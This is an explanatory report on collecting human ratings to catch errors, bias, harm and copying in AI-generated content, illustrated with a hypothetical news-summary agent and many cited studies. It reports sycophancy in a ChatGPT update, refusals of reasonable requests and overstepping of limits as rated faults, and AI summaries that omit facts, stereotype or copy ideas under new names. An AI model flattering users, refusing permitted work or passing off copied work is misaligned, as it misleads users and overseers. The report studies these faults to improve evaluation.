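# Using human feedback to correct bias, errors and harm in AI-generated content

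## What human feedback on generated content is and what it is meant to correct

Human feedback on AI-generated content consists of judgments collected from people about what AI systems write or draw. These people, called raters, may be paid workers, volunteers, experts or ordinary users. What they judge is called an output, which may be an answer, an article, a note or an image. A rating is a judgment of one output on a stated scale, such as helpful or not helpful. Developers and publishers use ratings to stop a bad output, repair it, or change the system so that it produces fewer like it.

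Human feedback had an early success in summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the summarizer then trained on that model's scores. By 2026, feedback from users of live products was being used for the same kind of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into training signals and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

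### A news agent and its faults

A hypothetical news site runs an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. The agent reads incoming articles, picks the ones worth covering and publishes 10,000 short summaries a day without an editor's approval. Most are fine, but some are false, some are slanted against a group of people, some copy the source article almost word for word, and a few are dangerous to act on. Real newsrooms have tried smaller versions of this. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that The Daily Beast experimented with AI for 150-word news summaries and that an error got through despite guardrails.

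An **error** is a false or unsupported statement in an output. To find one, a rater needs a single output and a reference to check it against, such as the source article for a news summary. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) checked 41,331 summaries that three web browsers produced from 13,777 US political news articles. An AI model split each summary into sentences and labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its labels agreed with human labels 94% of the time on a sample of 880 sentences. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article could neither confirm nor refute.

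Unsupported claims can still be true. Most of the inaccuracies that Xia and colleagues examined by hand came from loose wording or from added background that tended to be true. About 5% of the inaccuracies, or less than 1% of all sentences, were fabrications. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that one in nine claims in those summaries lacks support in its cited source. That figure, too, does not show how many of the claims are false.

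The unit counted affects an error rate as much as the definition does. Suppose the news agent writes five sentences per summary and errs at the browsers' rate. Then 1,250 of its 50,000 sentences a day contradict their source. If those sentences are spread at random, about 12% of the summaries, or 1,200 a day, contain at least one. By the same arithmetic, 61% of the summaries contain at least one sentence without full support, although 83% of the sentences are fully supported. The unit also matters when reading results that look much worse, such as those from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of whole answers had at least one significant issue and 20% had major factual errors. The assistants also had the harder job of finding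 and combining sources, whereas the browsers only had to condense one article.

**Bias** is a systematic difference in how outputs treat groups or viewpoints, and a single output rarely shows it. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examined the model that writes summaries on Apple's phones and computers. The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories in four versions, varying only the protagonist's ethnicity, and ran each version through the model ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time for White protagonists, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian. A rater who sees one summary that begins with "a Hispanic man" has no reason to object, because the story used those words too. Ten summaries per group would also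 be too few to show the gap between White and Black protagonists reliably, because the standard error of the difference would be about 22 percentage points, twice the gap itself. With the audit's 2,000 summaries per group, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points if each summary counts as independent, so the gap is clear. Audits that cover many groups, languages and models are far larger. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used 1.9 billion data points.

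A gap between groups in the summaries also does not prove that the summarizer is biased, because the gap may come from the source articles. Steen and Markert (2023) found in *Bias in News Summarization* that 62% of the gendered words in one standard collection of news articles, and 74% in another, were male. They then ran dummy summarizers on the articles. One picked sentences at random, so it could not amplify any bias, but it scored 0.15 on the first collection against a standard of equal mentions, where 0 means unbiased. Another, which deliberately favoured male words in sports stories and female words in family stories, scored only 0.02.

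Steen and Markert's remedy was to keep real articles, swap only the names, titles and pronouns, and compare the summaries. One of their measures, for what they call inclusion bias, takes the share *p* of people from each group in the source articles whom the summaries go on to mention. For groups A and B, with A the more often mentioned, the score is

[*p*A / (1 − *p*A)] ÷ [*p*B / (1 − *p*B)] − 1.

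If the news agent mentions 60% of the men in its source articles and 50% of the women, the odds of being mentioned are 1.5 for men and 1 for women, so the score is 1.5 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0.5. The models that Steen and Markert tested scored close to zero. Where gender bias appeared, it was often in people the models had made up.

A system can also be biased when it is about equally accurate for each group. In the browser audit, Microsoft Edge's summaries were about as accurate for left-leaning outlets (88.5% of sentences supported) as for right-leaning ones (88.0%). But Edge toned down the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. A fact-checker checking the summaries one at a time would have passed both sets at about the same rate and missed this difference.

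**Harm** is damage that an output does to its user, to the people it describes or to the public. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) separates bias that affects a group's access to resources from bias that misrepresents the group or leaves it out, and both can do damage. An output can also cause harm without containing an error. In January 2026 Google withdrew AI summaries for some searches about liver tests. According to Android Authority, the summaries had listed standard ranges without mentioning that the numbers vary a lot from person to person. A correct standard range can still lead a sick reader to believe that a result is normal. Similarly, a copied summary may be accurate and even-handed but take readers away from the publisher who paid for the reporting. Many errors are harmless, such as the contradictions in the browser audit that confused a singular with a plural.

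### The forms feedback takes

| Form | What the rater does | What it does not record |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Scores one summary, say from 1 to 10 | Why the score is low |
| Preference comparison | Picks the better of two summaries | Whether either is fit to publish |
| Thumbs up or down | Taps a button while reading | The reason, and the view of everyone who did not tap |
| Flag | Reports a named problem, such as "false" | Problems missing from the menu |
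| Written correction | States what is wrong and what should replace it | How common the fault is |
| Expert review | Checks the summary against its source by set criteria | How ordinary readers take it |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. But comparing two false summaries still produces a winner. A written comment carries much more information than a comparison. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model that learned from only 100 comments wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time (plus or minus five points). For a version trained on its own first drafts, without the comments, the figure was 44%.

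Expert review is careful but covers few items. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators with graduate training in journalism or related fields compared corrected and uncorrected summaries of 50 items, half a percent of the news agent's output for one day. They had the source articles, saw the two versions in random order and did not know which was corrected.

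Users also give feedback without meaning to, by keeping a piece of text, rewriting it or complaining in the next message. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) calls this implicit feedback, and also distinguishes judgments of a whole output from judgments of its parts. If only one sentence in a five-sentence summary is wrong, a thumbs-down on the whole summary doesn't show which one.

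The form of feedback affects which faults it reveals. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared several sources of criticism of the same AI-generated websites. Critiques of the code raised about 15 issues per site, while the other sources raised between two and four. People's written comments focused on filters, sorting and the checkout, while critiques inferred from how people used the sites focused on search. A longer list of issues is not necessarily better, but a developer who used only one source would have fixed different problems depending on which source it was.

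### Where a rating can act

The narrowest use of feedback is to correct a single output. An editor who sees a low rating can block the summary, edit it or label it. This works within minutes and can prevent harm if done before publication. But each summary requires a human judgment. At two minutes each, checking all 10,000 summaries takes 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. This approach also corrects only the output under review. When Google withdrew its liver-test summaries, it first removed them for particular phrases. Storyboard18 reported that the Guardian, whose investigation had exposed the problem, found that rewordings such as "lft reference range" still brought up AI summaries, though checks several hours later found none.

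Adding a warning label to content takes less work than editing it, but is less effective because the fault remains and readers have to allow for it themselves. They can do that only if they notice the label. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, argues that Google gave its warnings on medical summaries too little prominence.

A rating can instead lead to changes in the system around the model, meaning its instructions, its filters, the sources it reads and the order in which it works. A publisher can often make such a change in hours or days, and it applies to every later output from the same setup. The bluntest change is to switch a feature off, as Apple did in January 2025 with AI summaries for news and entertainment apps, after its phones attributed to the BBC a false headline saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Apple also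 put the remaining summaries in italics, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that the news summaries later returned with a warning and a footer naming their origin. The switch-off did not affect summaries of personal messages, where AI Forensics says the same distortions occur.

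Rewriting a model's instructions can fail to correct bias in its output. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models produce 2,000 summaries of European Parliament debates. Most of the models neglected speakers from the middle of a debate, and telling them to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect. It did help to summarize each speech separately under fixed headings such as position and proposal, merge the results by theme, and only then write the final summary. Speakers of languages other than English and members of some party groups still fared worse.

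Training has the widest effect because it changes the model itself, typically by rewarding outputs like those that raters preferred. It therefore affects summaries on subjects that no rater saw, and so do mistakes in the ratings. Training also requires a great deal of data and a round of tests before release. Each of Cursor's five-hour cycles uses billions of tokens, or word fragments, from user interactions. A news site that rents its model from another company may not be able to train it.

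OpenAI's response to a faulty update of ChatGPT's model shows the difference in speed. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Working out what had gone wrong in training took longer than either step.

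A rating doesn't correct anything until somebody acts on it. Tani (2025) reported in *'Iterate through'* that The Washington Post had testers mark scripts for an AI-generated podcast as publishable or not, and that between 68% and 84% failed in three rounds. The testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the problem. Still, the internal review concluded that further small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much. The Post released the podcast anyway, with a label saying it could make errors.

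### What a rating records

A rating depends on what a person noticed and valued. To help correct the output, it must reflect what is wrong with it, but the person may miss a problem or value the wrong things.

Omissions are especially easy to miss. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems to summarize short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. Every sentence in such a summary can be true, so a reader who has not seen the clip has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Seeing the event protects readers only partly, because when people who had watched it read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory shifted towards the text. Readers of the news agent have even less protection, since its summaries are meant to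 save them from reading the articles they would need to check.

Software that compares texts can miss errors that a human reader would catch. Cunningham and colleagues made up a three-person debate about office spending and scored several summaries of it with BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 and an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62, though any human reader of the debate would rank the paraphrase higher.

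Ratings also reflect what people value. Xia and colleagues found that 80% of unclear articles became clearer when summarised, and readers who like clarity will rate such summaries well even if they are slanted or omit a fact. OpenAI saw a related problem with the faulty ChatGPT update. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and believes this probably helped make the model sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers users wanted to hear even when they were untrue or against users' interests. The company still holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also found that users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. A publisher who counts thumbs on 10,000 summaries a day therefore gets a total that mixes reports of faults with a preference for agreement.

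## Writing rating questions on quality, relevance, accuracy and harm

An overall score from 1 to 5 combines different judgments, as a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does. A rater who gives a summary a 4 has weighed its accuracy, clarity, length and tone against each other, but the publisher sees only the score.

### How much a falsehood costs

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much each kind of error lowers an overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most generated by four language models of the time and the rest written by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors. These covered harm, grammar, repetition, format, relevance,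 factual errors, misrepresentation of the request, self-contradiction, refusal of a reasonable request, and overstepping a chatbot's limits, for example by offering to make a phone call.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's scores from the errors the second group had marked. Its weights show how many points each error took off the overall score.

| Error | Points lost |
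|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 or more |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Off-topic or irrelevant material | 0.60 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misrepresenting the request (for a summary, the source article) | 0.21 |
| Harm, bad grammar, overstepping, self-contradiction | 0 |

A factual error cost about a third of a point, less than half as much as a wrong format. Repetition lowered scores too.

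Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe, so the data held almost no harmful outputs to learn from. The zero for harm therefore does not mean that raters are indifferent to it. An average score is also a poor way to detect harm when harm is rare. If 20 of the news agent's 10,000 daily summaries are dangerous and raters take two points off each, the day's average falls by 0.004 points, which nobody would notice.

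Asking raters directly about factual errors helps only if they can spot them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone and hid these instructions from the raters. The researchers also checked about 300 outputs themselves, but only about 60 per tone, so their figures are rough. Raters reported factual errors in 4.3% of outputs with no special tone, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. With the authoritative tone, the raters' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The gap was smallest with the cautious tone, at 7.1% and 12.5%, but the researchers' figure was well above the raters' in every case. Raters also gave higher overall scores to texts that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), although better texts may also sound more confident.

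### What a relevance score catches

Relevance is whether an output deals with what the reader asked for, and raters are good at judging it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an output with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced text lower than the output beside it more than 97% of the time, and they marked it as irrelevant. A relevance question also helps detect missing answers. When the cautious tone raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, raters reported more relevance errors. The question also covered "information that is not relevant to the request", so raters could use it to report padding.

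A relevance score does not measure whether an answer is true. If a reader asks whether a recalled medicine is safe to keep taking, "yes, carry on" and "no, stop" are equally relevant, but the wrong one could put the reader in hospital. A slanted summary can also be entirely relevant.

Evidence from AI search suggests that users often favor answers that look well supported, even when the citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems and chose the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. A one-unit rise in the study's normalized measure of supporting citations was associated with 33% higher odds of winning (coefficient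 0.285), and the same rise for irrelevant citations with 31% higher odds (0.273). These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes.

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature were stricter about citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its expert raters favored supporting citations and marked answers down for irrelevant ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 *SciArena* comparisons, allowing for differences in length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a more varied set of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second dataset, of 169 comparisons, raters penalized answers whose citation numbers did not match their reference lists. Raters in both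 datasets could open the cited sources, which may explain their stricter judgment. Their expertise may also explain it, and they could spot a mismatched reference list without opening any sources.

### Scale or comparison

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score single AI answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare the same answers in pairs, picking the better one or calling the two equal. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

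That number overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which may mean only that the answers were close. In 14%, the methods picked opposite winners. Still, when both methods picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Some of this disagreement would have appeared even if the method had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. "Slightly better" choices changed so often that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

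The form of the question can also change which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of a model, one guided by scores and one by comparisons. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-guided version gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model and the score-guided version gained 5.3. When people judged by score, the comparison-guided version gained 4.3 points and the score-guided version gained 5. A team that uses the same form to collect feedback and test the result may therefore see an improvement that would look much smaller with the other form.

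The order of the answers also affects comparisons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that AI judges picked a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the shift reached 25 points. Human raters may be more or less prone to this, but randomizing the order takes almost no effort.

Raters may not use the middle of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), people rated research questions on effort, evidence and grounding from 1 to 5, and more than 85% of their ratings were a 1 or a 5. Yes/no ratings would have provided nearly the same information.

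The best type of question depends on the decision the ratings will inform. The news agent writes one summary per article and an editor must decide whether it is fit to publish, so yes/no questions about particular faults are the most useful. Comparisons are useful for choosing between two versions of the agent's instructions.

### One score or several

Separate questions make it easier for raters to agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. This is probably because raters giving an overall preference must weigh helpfulness against risk, and people weigh them differently.

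Training results also favor separate labels, though less clearly. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a model trained on separate labels scored 85.6% on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness, against 65.1% and 68.6% for one trained on a single mixed ranking. The researchers blamed the ambiguity of the mixed rating task, but the better model also used a different training method, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found an advantage for separate labels, but it changed the method at the same time too.

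Raters may not judge each aspect of a text independently, even when each has its own question. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an off-topic text, the raters also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions told them to judge each error on its own. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a text and that this impression affects all their answers. One remedy is to have different people rate accuracy and quality.

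The order of questions also affects scores. Overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when they came from raters who had just looked for those errors than when they came from raters who had not. If a publisher wants an overall score, that question should come last on the form.

### General or harm-specific questions

To measure harm, Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response was "unsafe, harmful or likely to cause offence in some way". This combines at least two questions, one about danger and one about offence. A summary that gets a drug dose wrong could endanger a patient without offending anyone, while an accurate report of a politician's insult may offend many readers but put none of them at risk.

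Raters fill in such gaps themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people interpret identical questions differently and sometimes make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A harm label can therefore depend heavily on who answered, though these results don't show which verdicts were right.

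A specific question leaves less to interpretation because it names who might suffer and how. For the news agent, the questions could include "Could a reader who acts on this summary be injured or lose money?" and "Does it accuse a named person of something the article doesn't?" But raters may overlook a harm that isn't listed, so the form also needs an open question about anything else that worries them.

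### Evidence required or not

Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the raters reported only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers found. One reason may be that they had little time to look anything up. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs, and the median rate across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. In that time, a rater had to read a prompt and two outputs and answer seven error questions about each output.

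If a form only asks raters to check a claim, an editor can't tell whether they did. If it requires them to paste in the sentence from the article that supports or contradicts the claim, they at least have to open the article, and the editor can verify the answer in seconds. None of the experiments described here compared a form that required evidence with one that didn't, so they don't measure how large the benefit would be. Every required quotation takes time, so a publisher could limit the requirement to claims that would do damage if false, such as accusations, medical advice and figures.

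### Authorship shown or hidden

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, gave crowdworkers a news article and two summaries of it, one by a person and one by an AI model, and asked which presented "the most relevant information in a clear manner". Raters chose the human summary 45.0% of the time without labels, 60.8% with correct labels and 23.5% when the researchers swapped the labels, although the texts came from the same pool. Relevance and clarity don't depend on who wrote a text, so the labels biased raters' choices even though the question was fairly narrow.

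Expectations about a particular model have a similar effect. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a description that matched it, oversold it or undersold it. Before they started, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, not the description. A publisher comparing two versions of its agent should therefore not tell raters which one is new.

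People's opinions of AI writing in general also poorly predict how they rate particular passages. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists to rate passages from research papers and AI-polished versions of them. The specialists found the polished versions clearer and more exciting, but made negative comments about AI.

Raters who work for the news agent's publisher know that AI wrote everything they see. Mixing in some unlabeled human summaries would make them less sure who wrote each one and provide a baseline for comparison. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models.

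### Four criteria tried on 57 people

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested separate criteria on a system that rewrites harmful AI answers. The 57 participants, all from one multinational company, first rated rewritten answers for fairness and relevance without seeing the originals. Then they compared each original with its rewrite and chose between them, with three examples for each criterion.

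| Criterion | What it meant | Chose the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Free from favoritism, discrimination and prejudice | 88% |
| Harm removal | Removes the harms in the original | 66% |
| Relevance | Helps the user complete the task, and is correct | 63% |
| Faithfulness | Keeps the meaning of the original | 51% |

Across all criteria, participants chose the rewrite 66.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't show that the rewrites did far better on fairness than on faithfulness.

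Participants chose the rewrite as more faithful half the time, even though the original answer keeps its own meaning perfectly and a strict reading of the definition would never favor the rewrite. This suggests that they were answering some other question, such as which text they liked better. In interviews, one participant said that faithfulness overlapped with their idea of relevance. The study also included factual correctness in its definition of relevance, whereas Hosking and colleagues had asked about it separately, so high relevance can mean different things in different studies.

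The figure for harm removal is an average over three questions, and it depends heavily on which questions were used. Participants chose the rewrite 98% of the time for a question about moral values and 90% for one about self-defense, but only 9% for one about patriotism.

The interviews also show that relevance can outweigh concern about harm. When asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, the system had given a safe, general answer, and some participants preferred the original response because it at least answered the question. "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help," one of them said. Typing errors made people trust an answer less and judge it less fair. Participants also gave the rewrites lower scores once they could see the originals, perhaps because seeing both side by side made them more critical. Showing raters the source article next to a news summary might have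 the same effect.

### A worked rating form

Suppose the news agent reads an article about a city's housing benefits. Auditors checked 400 claims and found mistakes in 12. Council staff had made nine of the mistakes and claimants had made three, one of them a recent immigrant. The auditors found no fraud, and the council promised closer checks. The agent publishes this:

"Auditors have uncovered fraud in the city's housing benefit system. Of 400 claims they checked, 12 contained false information, including one from a recent immigrant. The council has promised closer checks."

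The summary is short, clear and on topic, but it is false and singles out an immigrant while leaving out the staff who made most of the mistakes.

On a single-score form, raters only score how good the summary is from 1 to 5. If they would give a faultless summary 4.0, then using Hosking and colleagues' weights as a rough guide, a factual error would lower the score by 0.35 and misrepresenting the article by another 0.21, leaving 3.44. This estimate includes no deduction for the slant because none of the ten error questions covered it. An accurate summary that ran over the length limit would lose 0.76 and score 3.24, so a publisher who blocked the lowest-scoring summaries would block the accurate one first. The inaccurate summary could score even higher than 3.44, since the weights come from errors that a second group of raters had noticed. If nobody notices the invented fraud, the summary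 would still score 4.0.

A separated form asks about each fault and requires evidence for the serious ones. A rater who has read the article might fill it in like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary stick to the article's subject, without padding? | Yes | None required |
| Does the article support every statement? | No | The article reports that auditors found no fraud |
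| Does it leave out a fact that would change a reader's view? | Yes | Council staff made nine of the 12 mistakes |
| Does it single out a group without good reason? | Yes | It mentions the immigrant but not the other two claimants |
| Could it damage a reader, a person or a group? | Yes | Readers may blame immigrants for fraud that did not happen |
| How clear is the writing, from 1 to 5? | 5 | None required |

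The publisher can now set a rule that an unsupported accusation blocks publication, however high the summary scores for clarity. An editor can also see from the answers what to repair, which here means deleting the fraud claim, adding the staff mistakes and dropping the reference to the immigrant. One summary that singles out a group may be an accident, but if raters report this in many of the agent's stories about immigrants and few of its other stories, the publisher has a sign of bias to investigate.

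The separated form still depends on the rater opening the article. A rater who doesn't will see a fluent, confident summary with plausible numbers and answer that everything is supported. To catch this, the form can require raters to quote the article for "yes" as well as "no" whenever a summary accuses someone. The rater would then have to look for a sentence reporting fraud, which the article doesn't contain.

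## Rating originality in single outputs and across many

The form above has no question about originality. The obvious one to add is "How original is this summary, from 1 to 5?", and a publisher might expect it to catch two faults. One is copying, in which the agent takes text or ideas from a source without credit. The other is sameness, in which many summaries each look fresh but repeat one another. A rater can find copying in a single summary if they have the source or are willing to look for it, but they can only find sameness by comparing summaries.

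### Copying

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research proposal each, and had an AI agent write proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into one style so that the tone wouldn't give away the author. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each proposal. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

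The review form encouraged people to search online for related work, but it told them to name similar papers only if they gave a low score. A reviewer who hadn't searched could therefore justify a 7 more easily than a 3. Reviews took 32 minutes on average, and 80 of the 298 linked to earlier papers that made a proposal less novel.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were copied and to look for the originals. The experts scored 50 documents from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 meant that a large part of it came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. After this check, seven documents had a 5 and five had a 4, or 24% in all. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta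 and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

Four of the 50 documents were examples that Si and colleagues had published, so experts judged them under both sets of instructions. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave one of them a 5 and another a 4. The one with a 5 proposed a way to measure how confident a language model is in its answers. Its method matched a 2023 paper part by part but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". That paper's authors confirmed the match. Si and colleagues' reviewers had given the same proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, just above the bar for a major conference.

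The instruction probably mattered because it changed what the experts compared. To find the earlier work a proposal copied, an expert has to ignore the vocabulary and compare the methods. An expert scoring novelty can answer from memory, and may then rate a copied proposal higher because its terms are unfamiliar.

The 24% is not an estimate of how much copying the first group of reviewers missed, because the studies shared only four documents. The figure also covers 36 new proposals from a smaller run of the same agent and ten papers from a different system, The AI Scientist. Each expert chose three out of five new proposals and may have picked the ones that looked familiar. Experts who expect copying may also exaggerate it, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. But a search can miss the source, which would make the figure too low.

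The biggest gap is that Gupta and Pruthi's experts saw no human-written proposals. Si and colleagues' reviewers complained that some of the human proposals barely changed existing methods, so a search for copying might have found some there too. If 24% of the AI proposals in Si and colleagues' study were copies and should have scored 3, the form's score for "you can find very similar ideas", the AI average would fall to 5.01, still slightly above the human one. If the copies should have scored 1, it would fall to 4.53 and the AI lead would disappear, unless some of the human proposals were also copies.

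Later systems have earned high novelty scores, but it remains unclear whether they copy less. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, had six experts rate five proposals from different multi-step research systems, and the best two averaged 4.17 out of 5. They take this as evidence that such systems copy less. But they did not search for copied sources, and the "resonance graph" proposal shows that a copy can score well when nobody runs that search.

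Software can do part of the searching. Gupta and Pruthi had an AI model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether other tools could detect the copying. Two language models from 2024 identified about 89% of the copies when given the original paper. When they had to find the original through an academic search engine, one identified 51% and the other 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 it received. All the test documents were copies, so these figures don't show how often the tools would flag original work as copied.

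The news agent's publisher has an easier problem, because it knows which article each summary came from. Software can highlight the phrases that the summary and article share, and a rater can decide whether they are more than names and standard terms. Detecting copying from any other source still requires a search. For a sample of summaries, the publisher could ask raters to find the closest earlier text and say what the summary adds to it, instead of asking "How original is this?"

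### Why a single output cannot show sameness

One batch might contain 20 good summaries that each take a different angle, and another might contain one of those summaries 20 times. A rater who sees one summary at a time, with no memory of the others, has no reason to score the second batch lower. A rater who read the whole batch would notice the repetition at once, but a publisher that spreads 10,000 summaries a day over many raters shows each of them only a few.

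Si and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked their agent for 4,000 ideas on each topic. They listed its earlier ideas in the instructions and told it to avoid repetition, but only about 200 were distinct. Fiction has the same problem. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) shows stories that differ in their details but follow the same plot. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) counted names in stories by 20 models and found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. "Elara" is one of the common names. It suits a heroine well, so a reader would have to see many stories before the repetition became tiresome.

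### How ratings can narrow outputs

Ratings may even make outputs more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They describe a rating as a sum:

score = true quality + α × familiarity + noise.

Familiarity is the logarithm of the probability that a base model assigns to the text. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it assigns common phrasing a high probability. The weight α is zero if raters don't care about familiarity and positive if they prefer it.

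To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* used a dataset in which people had rated AI answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, it tested whether the more familiar answer got the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α with two different base models were 0.57 and 0.65, give or take 0.07. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar text may be clearer or better organized, so part of the preference may be deserved.

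Training on such ratings strengthens the preference. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, and apply a penalty of strength β to keep the trained model close to the original. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β.

Suppose the news agent's model can frame a housing story in three equally good ways, and originally uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the power is 3. Cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. No rater disliked the second and third framings, but their combined share of the summaries falls from 50% to 22%. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, since it would reproduce the raters' preference for familiar text.

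Training on example answers, as well as on ratings, may make a model's writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training and measured how easily an unrelated model could predict their stories. The stories became 7% to 9% less surprising in one family and about 24% in the other. Almost all of the change came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before they had learned from any preferences.

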